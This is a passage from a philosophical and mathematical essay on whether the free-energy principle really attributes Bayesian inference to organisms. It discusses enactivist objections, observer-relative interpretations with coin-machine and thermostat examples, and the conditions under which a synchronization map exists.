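Bruineberg and colleagues argue that an organism seeks grip on its situation, meaning that it is well placed to act on the affordances that matter to it. They describe internal states as states of readiness for action. A cold shower looks inviting to someone who is too hot, but would not on another day. People feel drawn to answer a ringing phone when they are alone, but not in the middle of a conversation. Bayesian theories of the brain explain such differences by precision, the weight the brain gives a signal according to its reliability. Bruineberg and colleagues think the weight also depends on the person's skills, habits and needs, which no amount of sensory evidence would reveal.

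A defender of inference can accept most of this. Doctors and engineers routinely combine probabilities with preferences, and a biased inference is still an inference. The person under water also needs to know where the rope is. Bruineberg and colleagues allow that the state of the environment may matter for some kinds of grip, so the need for action does not rule out something inside the organism that represents the world.

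Their argument is stronger against the idea that the steady-state distribution is a model of the world. A distribution of body temperatures that peaks at 37 °C describes the body's usual temperature, and in the theory it also acts as a target. Beliefs in the everyday sense are supposed to change in response to evidence, but a body that has overheated in the sun does not raise its target to match the evidence, and doing so would be dangerous.

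Planning is harder for Bruineberg and colleagues to explain. A bacterium can perhaps manage by coupling with what is in front of it, but people prepare for things that are absent or years away, which seems to require representing them. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that planning and imagining may reuse skills that first developed for dealing with things at hand, and that people also arrange their surroundings to support their thinking. They say that how much each contributes is an empirical question, and they leave open whether some cases require representations. They do conclude that if inference under the principle requires no more than synchrony, it gives no reason to reject even radical forms of enactivism.

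### History and what matters to an organism

Bruineberg and colleagues want to keep the free-energy principle but reinterpret it. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer argue in *Laying down a forking path* (2022) that a non-representational interpretation does not address the underlying problem, which is the assumption of a steady state.

When Di Paolo and colleagues say that living things have histories, they mean that an organism's variables change, not just its states, and so do the laws and constraints that govern those variables. An infant who learns to walk, for example, acquires patterns of muscle activity that no description of her crawling contained. Enactivists build such changes into their definition of adaptivity, an organism's capacity to steer away from conditions that would kill it. The organism does this by changing how it interacts with its environment, which alters the dynamics that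 produced its old distribution of states.

The objection matters for inference because the prior, the posterior and the synchronization map all come from the steady-state distribution. Without a stable distribution, there is no fixed standard for judging whether an internal state encodes the right belief.

Di Paolo and colleagues consider two possible solutions. The first treats a whole life as a single steady state, within which the organism moves between smaller regimes such as crawling and walking. But if those moves had a steady distribution, everything a person does would be statistically routine, and learning to drive is not. The second gives each regime its own steady state, with no fixed distribution governing the moves between regimes. The theory would then not cover those moves, during which free energy need not fall and where, for enactivists, much of the interesting activity takes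 place. Models that track sequences at several timescales do not solve the problem either, because they may follow a new pattern once it has settled but do not generate it.

This is a strong objection to a universal theory of life and mind, but a weaker one to the narrower claim about inference. Friston and colleagues require only a distribution that holds over the timescale on which the thing exists, so if a cell's distribution is stable for an hour, the derivation can apply for that hour. Di Paolo and colleagues reply that this gives up the claim to a universal principle, because the theory gives no way to tell when its assumption will fail. They may well be right, but a limited principle could still be true of a bacterium while its distribution is stable.

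Their other argument is about meaning. The processes that make up an organism are precarious, meaning that each would run down without the others. Food, poison and heat are therefore good or bad for the organism, and enactivists use the term "sense-making" for how it deals with the world in these terms. By contrast, a crystal lasts without having to remake itself once it has formed, and two clocks are not harmed when they fall out of step.

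Di Paolo and colleagues argue that information depends on sense-making of this kind. A potter learns which differences in the clay matter by handling it, and until then they carry no information for her. A model of her inferences would start from a list of relevant variables, but what needs explaining is how they became relevant. The world also affects organisms in ways other than by informing them. A drink of water quenches thirst, which is different from learning a useful fact. Weightlessness makes a cosmonaut's body less dense without informing it that it should become so.

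These examples show that there is more to an organism than inference, but they don't show that inference is absent. The cosmonaut may be making inferences even though the cosmonaut's bones are not. Di Paolo and colleagues regard history and the steady state as incompatible assumptions, but they treat the dispute over the world's role as a challenge that further work might meet. They don't claim an impossibility proof, and they don't object to researchers using models based on the principle to analyse data.

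Kathryn Nave develops the worry about stability in her book *A Drive to Survive* (2025). According to her publisher, the free energy principle turns the drive for self-preservation into the single imperative that a living system must consistently exhibit the same "most likely" pattern of activity. Nave replies that organisms are inherently unstable. New Books Network's summary of the book contrasts this view with a tradition that explains purpose by feedback in both guided missiles and animals. A missile's controller keeps it on course, but the missile, unlike an organism, does not have to keep rebuilding itself to remain what it is. The title of Nave's doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), refers to an organism's need to sustain itself.

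Di Paolo and colleagues object that the steady state cannot accommodate change. Nave goes further by emphasizing instability, which casts doubt on whether survival should be described as staying the same at all. If it should not, low surprisal is a poor guide to what is good for an organism, and a belief that helps keep surprisal low need not be useful to it. But this doesn't affect the statistics of the Gaussian example, because its internal variable recovers the posterior whether or not anything in the system has metabolic needs.

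### Attempts at a truce

Some proponents of the principle have tried to compromise with enactivists. In *A tale of two densities* (2020), Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston deny that the theory's two central probability distributions, the generative model and the encoded belief, are map-like structures in the brain. They argue that both belong to a process of selecting actions, in which estimating the state of the world is only one step, and that the whole organism enacts the belief by behaving adaptively. They call this "enactive inference".

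This fits the bacterium fairly well. It no longer needs an inner description of sugar, because swimming towards the sugar is part of having the belief. If the belief adds nothing to the swimming, "belief" is another name for adaptive behaviour, and the claim is once again about as-if inference. If it does add something, the bacterium must be in a state that could be false as well as unhelpful, and the hard problem of content returns. Attributing the belief to the whole organism instead of the brain does not settle whether it has content. Di Paolo and colleagues would add that the organism still needs its steady state.

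In *Representation wars* (2021), Constant, Clark and Friston try to reconcile people who explain cognition by representations with people who explain it by the dynamics of coupled systems. They argue that the formal details of active inference leave room for both. That seems right about the formalism, but the clocks show why it cannot end the dispute. Much the same equations can describe a case in which nobody finds representation and a case in which many people do, so something other than the equations must distinguish the cases. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito likewise write that the status of representations "cannot merely be decided by appeal to formal frameworks".

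### Disagreements among enactivists

Enactivists disagree about how much meaning to attribute to simple organisms. Hutto and Myin, who defend radical enactivism, deny that basic minds have content, and they suspect that the notion of sense-making reintroduces it. If a bacterium makes sense of sugar as food, it seems to take the sugar to be food, and it could be mistaken. Thompson rejects the criticism. Kirchhoff conceded that nothing in the free-energy principle accounts for a meaningful perspective on the world, but he also argued that if sense-making does involve content, the enactive approach is in tension with the non-representational version of the principle that he defends. Di Paolo and colleagues remark that this second argument treats meaning as something the principle should not have, rather than something it lacks.

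They also differ over the principle. Julian Kiverstein, one of Bruineberg's co-authors, has treated an organism's autonomy as a consequence of minimising free energy, a link that Di Paolo and colleagues say nobody has established. Kirchhoff and Tom Froese take a middle position. They worry that a principle covering candle flames and clocks would imply that minds are nearly everywhere, and they would use enactive ideas about life to restrict it. Bruineberg, in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the 'I Can'*, distinguishes the enactive reading from both a cybernetic one and Helmholtz's, so rejecting unconscious inference does not by itself make someone an enactivist. Gärtner and Clowes (2017), who are sympathetic critics, deny in *Enactivism, Radical Enactivism and Predictive Processing* that radical enactivism is a revolution and think cognitive science does better with a variety of approaches.

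Bruineberg and colleagues follow Friston in saying that an organism *is* a model of its niche, by which they mean that its skills fit the place where it lives. Van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, thinks even this goes too far. He argues that the models are instruments scientists use to understand organisms, and that organisms do not use them to find their way around.

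## The view that beliefs are assigned by an observer

For Van Es, the models belong to the scientists who use them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a similar view of beliefs with his "intentional stance", in which an observer treats a system as a rational agent and works out what it will do from its supposed beliefs and desires. Dennett considers the stance justified when it predicts better than the physics of the system's parts. Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl, Simon McGregor and several collaborators have been developing a mathematical version of this idea with a different test. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose to check whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with the beliefs an observer assigns to it.

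On this view, the question of whether a bacterium believes that there is sugar in the water is incomplete until an observer supplies an interpretation. The observer can't choose just any interpretation, because some fit the bacterium and others don't.

### The interpretation map and the coin machine

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) begins with a machine that has a set of internal states, a set of possible inputs, and a rule, possibly random, for moving to the next state. The observer adds a model of some hidden thing that produces the inputs, and an interpretation map ψ, which assigns each internal state m a probability distribution over the hidden possibilities h.

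There are now two ways to get from a state and an input to a new belief. One can let the machine update and then interpret its new state, or interpret the old state and then apply Bayes' rule. The interpretation is consistent if the two routes always agree:

ψ(next state after m and s) = Bayes(ψ(m), s)

Virgo and colleagues call this requirement the consistency equation. If the hidden thing never changes, and m′ is any state that can follow m when the input is s, it becomes:

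ψ(h | m) p(s | h) = p(s | m) ψ(h | m′)

Here p(s | h) is the observer's model, and p(s | m) is the probability of the input under the belief assigned to m. The equation is Bayes' rule multiplied out, with the belief assigned to the new state in place of the posterior.

Their coin machine has two counters, one for heads and one for tails. Suppose both start at 1. The observer interprets the state (i, j) as a belief that the coin's chance of heads, h, follows a Beta(i, j) distribution, with density proportional to hⁱ⁻¹(1 − h)ʲ⁻¹. The starting state gives Beta(1, 1), which is uniform, so every value of h is equally likely. After three heads and one tail, the machine is in state (4, 2) and the belief is Beta(4, 2), with density 20h³(1 − h). The mean of Beta(i, j) is i/(i + j), so the predicted chance of heads is 2/3.

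Now the coin lands heads again. The machine moves to (5, 2), which the map sends to Beta(5,2), with density 30h⁴(1 − h). Bayes' rule multiplies the old density by h, the chance of heads, and divides by the predicted probability of heads, 2/3, which gives the same result. The two methods also agree for every other state and toss.

An observer who read (i, j) as Beta(2i, 2j) would fail the test, because the assigned beliefs would look sensible at each moment but update incorrectly. State (4, 2) would become Beta(8, 4), which also predicts heads with probability 2/3. Another head should turn Beta(8, 4) into Beta(9, 4), but the map gives Beta(10, 4).

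Their second machine has one counter, which goes up by one for heads and down by one for tails. The observer models the coin as landing heads either 75% or 25% of the time. If the counter starts at 0 and both possibilities are equally likely at that point, the odds that the coin favours heads are 3ᵏ to 1 when the counter is at k. Each head multiplies the odds by three and each tail divides them by three, exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

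The first machine can borrow this interpretation, because anyone who knows both its counts also knows their difference. It therefore has at least two consistent interpretations:

| Heads, tails | State | Chance of heads, Beta reading | Probability that the coin favours heads, two-coin reading | Chance of heads, two-coin reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1, 1) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 0 | (2, 1) | 67% | 75% | 62.5% |
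| 3, 1 | (4, 2) | 67% | 90% | 70% |
| 300, 298 | (301, 299) | 50.2% | 90% | 70% |

In the last row, one observer says the machine has learned that the coin is almost fair, while another says it is 90% confident that the coin is heavily biased. Nothing in the machine's dynamics is a reason to prefer either description. The one-counter machine can also be read in many ways. If the two kinds of coin land heads 60% and 40% of the time, a count of 2 means 69% confidence instead of 90%.

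If the coin is fair, the two-coin reading attributes a confident but false belief to the machine. This doesn't count against the interpretation, because consistency concerns how beliefs change, not whether they fit the world. The Beta reading can also fit the world badly. If heads and tails strictly alternated, the belief would settle near one half and never reflect the pattern, because the model treats the tosses as independent.

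Virgo and colleagues leave open whether facts outside the dynamics might single out one interpretation, for example if a designer intended it or evolution selected for it.

### How this differs from the free-energy principle

The free-energy principle's interpretation map pairs internal states with the beliefs they encode. Since the map and the model behind it both come from the steady state, the model cannot differ from the actual environment, as Biehl and Virgo point out. Their approach defines the model separately from the environment, so a machine can be in surroundings where its model is false.

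The consistency equation also doesn't require a steady state, so this account avoids Di Paolo and colleagues' objection that organisms with histories don't have one. However, the account no longer ties the beliefs to the real environment. An observer can even interpret a machine with no outputs as influencing the hidden thing it has beliefs about. Biehl and Virgo accept this consequence and say that such actions exist only in the interpretation.

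The strictness of this equation creates a difficulty for noisy systems. The equation requires every state that can follow m on a given input to carry the same posterior. If a discrete machine can pass from any state to any other, whatever the input, then all its states must carry the same belief, an interpretation Virgo and colleagues call trivial. This requirement depends only on which transition probabilities are zero, not on the size of the others.

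Their proof covers discrete machines. The same reasoning seems to apply to the three-variable Gaussian system, where noise can move the internal variable from any value to any other in a short time. If so, no map that distinguishes between its internal states satisfies the equation exactly. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the free-energy principle would need a different equation for approximate inference in continuous time, but they do not know whether the principle obeys such an equation.

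### A theorem about regulators

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. By a model they meant something that behaves like a simplified copy of the original, and their proof covered only regulators without unnecessary complexity. Researchers in artificial life have since built many agents that do their jobs without any apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) change what it takes to have a model so that they can prove a version of the theorem for every good regulator.

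In this model, an agent and an environment interact in discrete steps without randomness. The agent's state determines its action, the environment responds with a sensor reading, and the reading helps determine the agent's next state. The observer picks a good set, the combined states of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a regulating set R, a nonempty set of combined states that the system never leaves once inside.

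A thermostat should keep a room between 18 and 22 °C. At each step the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one if it is off. The sensor then reads "cold" at 19° or below, "medium" at 20°, and "warm" at 21° or above. A cold reading switches the heater on, a warm one switches it off, and a medium one leaves it as it is. If the room starts at 19° with the heater on, the temperature cycles endlessly through 19°, 20°, 21° and 20°. The four combined states in this cycle form a regulating set.

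The beliefs come straight from that set. For an agent in state m, they are the environment states e that occur together with m in R:

ψ(m) = {e : (m, e) is in R}

When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19° or 20°, and when it is off, at 20° or 21°. These beliefs are lists of possibilities without probabilities, but they still update. Someone who knew that the heater was on and the room was at 19° or 20° could infer that it would next be at 20° or 21°. A medium reading would then leave only 20°, and a warm reading only 21°. In both cases, the thermostat's new belief includes the right temperature. Virgo and colleagues let agents forget, so the new belief can be less precise than the evidence allows, but it must not exclude any temperature that the evidence leaves open.

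They prove that beliefs defined in this way update consistently if and only if the combined system never leaves R. They also assign the agent a goal for each of its states, namely the environment states that the good set pairs with that state. Since R lies inside the good set, every belief implies that the current goal is met. Their theorem is therefore that an agent is a good regulator, with a given good set and regulating set, if and only if an observer can interpret it as having these beliefs about its environment and acting so that, according to its beliefs, it keeps succeeding.

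The proof is short because the two maps are the two sets "in disguise", as Virgo and colleagues put it. It needs fewer assumptions than *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) used for a related result. There the controller had to fully observe the thing it controlled, and its updated belief did not depend on what it observed.

The theorem is general enough to cover some odd cases. A doorstop holds a door open and has only one state, so the belief assigned to it is always that the door is somewhere in the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues grant that the theorem applies to the doorstop but advise against taking the interpretation seriously. Their example at the other extreme is a detective who eliminates suspects as clues come in, and whose assigned beliefs would follow the progress of the case. Many real agents lie somewhere between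 the two, and the theorem provides no measure of where.

The observer chooses where to draw the boundary of the agent, what the agent is trying to do, and how it does it, which is the choice of R. Even for the thermostat, a different choice of R changes the belief while the device and the goal stay the same. The thermostat's largest regulating set also includes temperatures from which the room settles into the cycle. If the observer chooses that set as R, a heater that is on means "18° to 21°" instead of "19° or 20°".

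The first two choices bear on the symmetry problem in Bruineberg and colleagues' clock example. Apart from a detail of timing, the definition of regulation treats agent and environment alike, so an observer could equally call the room the agent and the thermostat its environment. Virgo and colleagues accept this. They say that the beliefs and goals belong to the observer as much as to the agent, but that the patterns in the dynamics that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system.

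They mention some ways to reduce the observer's role. One is to study every possible boundary and goal at once, and another is to score the choices numerically. A third, from enactivism, is to count a state as good if the system still exists in it. That would give the bacterium a goal of its own, although someone would still have to decide what counts as the bacterium continuing to exist.

Virgo and colleagues also see a likeness between their belief map and the synchronization map, σ. The belief map comes from a set of states that the system never leaves, much as σ comes from a distribution that never changes. They do not know whether the connection can be made precise.

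### Goals and beliefs from outward behaviour

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, by McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), the observer knows only how a system would behave in response to any sequence of inputs, whereas the observers discussed so far looked inside the system. The mathematical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), likewise makes no reference to internal states. The observer imagines an environment in which some event counts as success, and asks whether the system's behaviour maximises the chance that success occurs at least once. If it does, the observer may attribute to the system the belief that it is in this environment and the goal of succeeding there.

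Every system passes this test, because the observer can imagine an environment in which success never depends on the agent's actions, and there all behaviour is equally good. McGregor and colleagues also prove that some goal and belief can make a system's behaviour uniquely best, so that no other behaviour would do as well, if and only if the system is deterministic. For any deterministic system, the observer can imagine an environment where any departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show that a system is an agent.

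Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once. On the first step it either succeeds and enters environment X, which happens 90% of the time, or fails and enters Y, and it cannot tell which it has entered. In X, action A would bring a second success, and in Y, action B would bring the first, so the agent should always choose B. An outside statistician would put the probability of X at 90%, but from the second step on the agent acts as if it were certainly in Y. McGregor and colleagues call the rule behind this "value-laden filtering", in which the attributed belief updates both on what the agent observes and on the assumption that the agent has not yet succeeded. The observer can avoid the extra assumption by imagining an environment in which success can happen only once. Either way, the belief that explains an action need not be the most accurate one available.

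McGregor and colleagues contrast their approach with work on the free-energy principle, which they say tends to seek "a single, privileged belief state" for a given system, tied to its actual or typical environment. They consider every belief that fits and leave the true environment out. They recognise that their framework therefore can't rank attributions, although Dennett thought the intentional stance much more useful for some systems than for others, and that it can't separate beliefs that are true in the same circumstances. Someone may believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, but the two beliefs would have the same effect on an ideal agent's behaviour.

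### What "as if" commits one to

Some of the free-energy principle's own developers also attribute the inference to the observer. Sakthivadivel (2022) argues in *Towards a Geometry and Analysis for Bayesian Mechanics* that it does not matter whether an agent is really inferring anything, since "we are performing inference about how the agent behaves". But an observer's description may still be true of the agent, and Michael Kirchhoff and Karl Friston have disagreed about how literally to take the claim that agents infer.

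In *The Idealized Mind*, Kirchhoff (2025) treats Bayesian models of the mind as idealizations, like the frictionless planes of physics and the infinite populations of biology. One of his examples is the spike train, the record of a neuron's firing that many neuroscientists treat as its message to other neurons. The record in his example is an average over many trials, which only the scientist receives, since no neuron has access to it. Elsewhere Kirchhoff writes that "the brain does not literally compute". He remains a scientific realist, however, and thinks it is a mistake to conclude that a theory is only a useful instrument because it contains idealizations. He and his co-authors call this mistake the literalist fallacy.

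In *The Physics of 'As If'*, his response in the Brains Blog's *Symposium* on the book, Friston says that "as if" expresses a mathematical equivalence that allows several interpretations. He argues that, at a suitable scale, the dynamics of neurons can be described as inference without approximation. He compares this with astronomy, where treating the moon as a sphere with a position and a velocity is exact at the relevant scale, although landing there requires knowing about the craters.

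Kirchhoff, in *Response to Karl Friston*, agrees that the description can be exact, but only because the theorist has idealized the moon. He compares Friston's principle to Galileo's law of equal heights, which says that a ball released at one edge of a U-shaped cavity climbs to the same height on the other side. Friction and air resistance keep any real ball from reaching that height. The law holds in an idealized model, and Kirchhoff thinks this doesn't count against Galileo or Friston.

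The two disagree less than the exchange suggests, since both accept that the equivalence holds under stated conditions. They differ over whether those conditions keep the description from being literal. The philosopher Frances Egan, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, objects that Kirchhoff's standard is too high. Every physical system is noisy, so by his reasoning laptops would not literally compute either. For Egan, a computational model of how the eye detects edges maps physical states to the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function. This mapping identifies a real causal organization, and the model can be approximately true of that organization.

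Egan seems right that idealization alone doesn't make a description non-literal. But the coin machine has no noise, and its two interpretations are both exact yet assign it different beliefs. A more accurate account of the machine would not settle which beliefs it holds. Friston's claim of exactness may answer Kirchhoff's objection, but it does not rule out a second interpretation that is just as exact.

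### Whether assigned beliefs explain anything

The obvious objection is that beliefs assigned in this way add nothing to the explanation. Anyone who knows the rule for the two counters can predict everything the machine will do without mentioning a coin, just as the mechanics of pendulums and a beam explained the clocks. Egan's work supports this objection as well as the defence. She argues in *Content is pragmatic* that representational content is not strictly necessary for explanation in cognitive science. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, summarise her position as the view that talk of content is a gloss that helps researchers but describes nothing real. So a causal organization can be real even if the beliefs an observer attaches to it are not.

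Defenders of the observer's view can reply that an interpretation is a falsifiable claim about dynamics. The Beta(2i, 2j) reading failed after one toss. A machine that remembers only the last toss cannot be learning an unknown bias either, because a second head in a row leaves it in the same state, whereas anyone unsure of the bias should become more confident that the coin favours heads. A successful interpretation is also informative. The Beta reading of the coin machine makes it clear that the order of the tosses is irrelevant and that one more head matters less after six hundred tosses than after two. Someone could derive these facts from the counting rule, but the interpretation brings them together and explains how they relate to learning.

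The test has a gap, however. Bayes' rule does not specify what to believe after an event of probability zero, so the consistency equation allows any belief in that case. An absurd reading of the last-toss machine therefore passes the test. In this reading, the machine is certain after heads that the coin has two heads, and certain after tails that it has two tails. Each change of result is then an event the machine took to be impossible, after which it becomes certain of the opposite. Virgo and colleagues noticed the gap and suggested several ways to close it, such as allowing only interpretations under which no input is impossible.

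Even with the gap closed, the reply addresses only part of the complaint. Requiring consistency rules out some interpretations, so an observer can't say whatever they like. But it can't do more than rule interpretations out, and for the coin machine it leaves several, each of which would explain what the machine does next equally well. To say that the machine acts as it does *because* it believes the coin is nearly fair, we need a reason to prefer that belief to the others.

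The free-energy principle offers a reason to prefer one map from internal states to beliefs over another, since it picks the map that matches the system's actual surroundings. Virgo and colleagues allow that the model closest to the true environment might count as the best one. This criterion is additional to consistency, and meeting it doesn't guarantee consistency, because a map that matches averages taken over a steady state need not turn each change of internal state into a step of Bayes' rule.

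## Whether the synchronization map exists and is unique

The free-energy principle can select the map that matches a system's actual surroundings only if such a map exists, and a Markov blanket does not guarantee that one does.

### The condition on blanket states

The recipe for the synchronization map fails if two blanket states share an expected internal state but not an expected external state, because a function gives only one output for each input. Da Costa and colleagues prove, as Lemma 2.1 of their paper, that this is the only obstacle. A map σ with σ(μ(b)) = η(b) for every blanket state exists if and only if, for any two blanket states b and b′:

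μ(b) = μ(b′) implies η(b) = η(b′)

In a Gaussian system with a Markov blanket, μ(b) = −Π_μ⁻¹ Π_μb b and η(b) = −Π_η⁻¹ Π_ηb b, where Π_μb and Π_ηb are the blocks of the precision matrix that link each side to the blanket. The condition then becomes:

ker Π_μb ⊂ ker Π_ηb

The kernel of a matrix, written ker, is the set of vectors that the matrix maps to zero. Here ker Π_μb contains every change in the blanket that leaves the expected internal state unchanged. The lemma requires each of these changes to leave the expected external state unchanged too, so the expected internal state may lose details of the blanket, but only those that don't change the expected external state.

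The condition almost always holds when there are at least as many internal variables as blanket variables. A change in the blanket state leaves the expected internal state the same only if it satisfies one equation for each internal variable, and these equations have one unknown for each blanket variable. If the entries of Π_μb were picked at random and there were at least as many equations as unknowns, then with probability 1 the only solution would be no change at all. No two blanket states would then share an expected internal state, so σ would exist whatever the outside was like.

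When there are fewer internal variables than blanket variables, some changes in the blanket are never reflected in the internal variables. If the links between the blanket and the external variables were also random, at least one of these changes would almost certainly make a difference to the external variables, and σ would not exist. Da Costa and colleagues mention the visual system, whose pathways compress the signal from the retina, so that many different ("hopefully similar") impressions produce the same signal in the cortex.

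The map σ can exist even if different blanket states share an expected internal state, as long as they also share an expected external state. For example, if the expected internal and external states both depend only on the sum of two receptors, the blanket states (1, 3) and (2, 2) share both, so σ exists. Ramstead and colleagues therefore require more than is necessary when they say that σ exists only if different blanket states always go with different internal states. Friston and colleagues, who pair internal states with sensory states instead of the whole blanket, require more internal than sensory states. They accept that this limits the principle to "large particles with a nontrivial internal dynamics".

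The argument from random numbers is weaker for organisms than it looks, because their wiring is not random and their sensory systems compress input. It also doesn't show how strong the link is. In the three-variable example, reducing the coupling between the internal variable and the blanket from 1 to 0.01 makes the expected internal state −0.005b. σ multiplies this by 100, and the result is still exactly the posterior mean, but the correlation between the internal and external variables falls from one third to about 0.003.

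### A boundary with no map

For a system that fails the condition, take two blanket variables, and let the inside couple only to b₁ and the outside only to b₂:

| Π | η | b₁ | b₂ | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b₁ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| b₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| μ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The entry linking η and μ is zero, so b₁ and b₂ together form a Markov blanket. The expected internal state is −b₁/2 and the expected external state is −b₂/2. The blanket states (0, 1) and (0, −1) both give an expected internal state of 0, but the expected external states are −0.5 and +0.5. The synchronization map σ therefore does not exist, because σ(0) would have to equal both −0.5 and +0.5.

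Internal and external states are completely independent here, so the lack of a synchronization map is unsurprising. But if b₁ and b₂ are also coupled to each other, with a precision entry of 1, internal and external states have a correlation of −¼, not much weaker than in the three-variable example. The expected states are still −b₁/2 and −b₂/2, so there is still no σ. Internal states can therefore covary with external ones, which was the weakest of the four claims, without a synchronization map.

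A synchronization map can also exist when the system receives no evidence about the outside. If the outside does not couple to the blanket at all, its expected state is 0 for every blanket state, and a function that always returns 0 satisfies the lemma. Every encoded belief then equals the posterior, which makes the inference perfect, but only because the posterior never differs from the prior.

The sampled system for which σ gave only zeros had one variable of each kind. In such a system, the condition fails only when the external variable is coupled to the blanket and the internal variable is not. Da Costa and colleagues write that internal states in such cases "do not fully represent external states", and call this a "partly degenerate type of representation". They add that one can always write down the formula for σ, but that it connects the expected internal and external states only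 under the lemma's condition. Da Costa repeats this caveat in his thesis.

"Partly" overstates the case for this example, since the internal variable is independent of everything else in the system. It fits larger systems better. If we add a second external variable to the four-variable system and couple it to b₁, the expected internal state gives the exact posterior mean for the new variable but still not for the original one behind b₂. Similarly, an organism might have a synchronization map for temperature but none for sugar, so it makes more sense to ask which features of the surroundings have a map than whether the organism has one.

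### A map without a Markov blanket

*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* shows that in linear systems the existence of σ is independent of the Markov blanket, though papers on the free-energy principle often present σ as a consequence of it. The general formula for σ uses only the covariances of the internal and external states with the variables between them, so whether the internal and external states remain related once those variables are fixed does not affect whether σ exists.

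The three-variable example shows this if the two zeros in its precision matrix become 0.5:

| Π | η | b | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| μ | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The states b no longer form a Markov blanket, because η and μ have a correlation of −¼ even when b is fixed. But the expected internal and external states are both −0.4b, so σ(μ) = μ, as before.

For example, someone who knows London's average temperature for a given date can make a good estimate of Paris's average for that date. But the date is not a Markov blanket between the two cities' temperatures. A warm spell often reaches both, so an unusually warm 3 May in London makes a warm 3 May in Paris more likely.

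Matching averages inside and outside an organism do not establish that a Markov blanket separates the two. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* finds Markov blankets only for special parameter values in the linear systems it studies, while Ramstead and colleagues argue that nearly all large systems have them.

The blanket also makes the posterior given b the right standard for judging a belief, because the internal state then adds no information about the external state beyond what b provides. In the system without a blanket, it does add information. If b is 0 and the internal state is 1, someone who sees only b expects the external state to be 0, but someone who sees both expects −0.25. The posterior given b is therefore not the best estimate available from that system's own states. Even when there is a blanket, it doesn't ensure that the internal state encodes a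 belief that meets the standard.

### Whether there is only one map

To get from a physical state to a belief, the theorist has to pick a blanket state to look up, decide what to do with internal states that are not the average for any blanket state, and attach a probability distribution to the result.

When several blanket states share an expected internal state, defining σ requires choosing one of them. Da Costa and colleagues use the pseudo-inverse to choose, and they note that any other choice would give the same σ as long as the lemma's condition holds. This is because all the candidates then share an expected external state.

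If the condition fails, the value of σ depends on which blanket state is picked. In the four-variable system with coupled blanket variables, every blanket state with b₁ = −2 has an expected internal state of 1. Da Costa and colleagues write σ in two ways, one using covariances and one using precisions, which agree whenever the condition holds. For an expected internal state of 1, the covariance version uses the blanket state with b₂ = 1.85 and gives −0.92, while the precision version uses the one with b₂ = 0 and gives 0.

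They also mention fitting σ to data. A straight line fitted to the averages in this system would have a slope of −⅔ and account for 44% of the variation in the expected external state, even though no σ exists. A fitted curve is therefore poor evidence for a synchronization map unless the averages deviate from it by no more than sampling error would produce.

Internal states that are not averages raise a more serious problem. Suppose there are two internal variables and one blanket variable, every variable has a precision of 2, and the blanket variable couples by 1 to each of the other three. The expected internal state is then (−b/2, −b/2), so the expected states all lie on the line where the two internal variables are equal. On that line σ is unique: it takes (m, m) to m. But noise pushes the actual internal state off the line almost all the time, and there the lemma says nothing. For the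 internal state (1, 0), some ways of extending σ give:

| Rule for extending σ | Mean of the encoded belief at (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| Read only the first internal variable | 1 |
| Read only the second | 0 |
| Covariance formula | 0.5 |
| Covariance formula, second variable in units a tenth of the size | 0.01 |
| Precision formula, second variable in those smaller units | 0.99 |

All five rules agree on the line. The last three come from the published formulas, so a change in the units of measurement alone can change the belief that the theory assigns to the same physical state. This is not an error in the lemma, because Da Costa and colleagues define σ only for expected internal states. But they then assign a belief to every internal state, which requires a rule for the others. In 2019 Friston assumed that some rule maps each internal state to an expected one. Some such rules are more natural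 than others, but the synchronization map does not determine which one to use.

Da Costa and colleagues set the distribution's covariance to that of the true posterior. Friston and colleagues say that one can "stipulatively" define the posterior as the distribution that the internal state encodes.

Minimising the KL divergence would not by itself determine this covariance. If every belief in the three-variable example had a variance of 1 instead of ½, the divergence would be 0.15 nats larger everywhere, and its minimum would still be at the expected internal state. The theorist fixes the variance by also requiring that the belief at the minimum equal the posterior exactly. Each expected internal state then has only one possible belief. This is how the principle avoids the several consistent readings of the coin machine, but nothing in the motion of the internal states imposes the requirement.

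### Several peaks and sudden jumps

In a Gaussian system the blanket state affects only the mean of the posterior, so a map between averages captures its whole effect. In other systems the blanket state can change more than the mean. Suppose the blanket registers wind speed and the external variable is a falling leaf's drift to the left or right. The expected drift is zero at every wind speed, so σ exists and always returns zero. But the spread of possible drifts grows with the wind, and a belief of fixed width cannot represent this. For the encoded belief to match the posterior in general, blanket states with the same expected internal state must share the whole posterior, and the beliefs must come from a family flexible enough to express it.

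A posterior with two peaks causes more trouble. Suppose b lies between −1 and 1, and the external state is close to +1 with probability (1 + b)/2 and otherwise close to −1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each value. The expected external state is b, so it changes smoothly with b. But the most probable external state jumps from −1 to +1 as b rises through 0, and at b = 0 it isn't unique because the two peaks are equally high.

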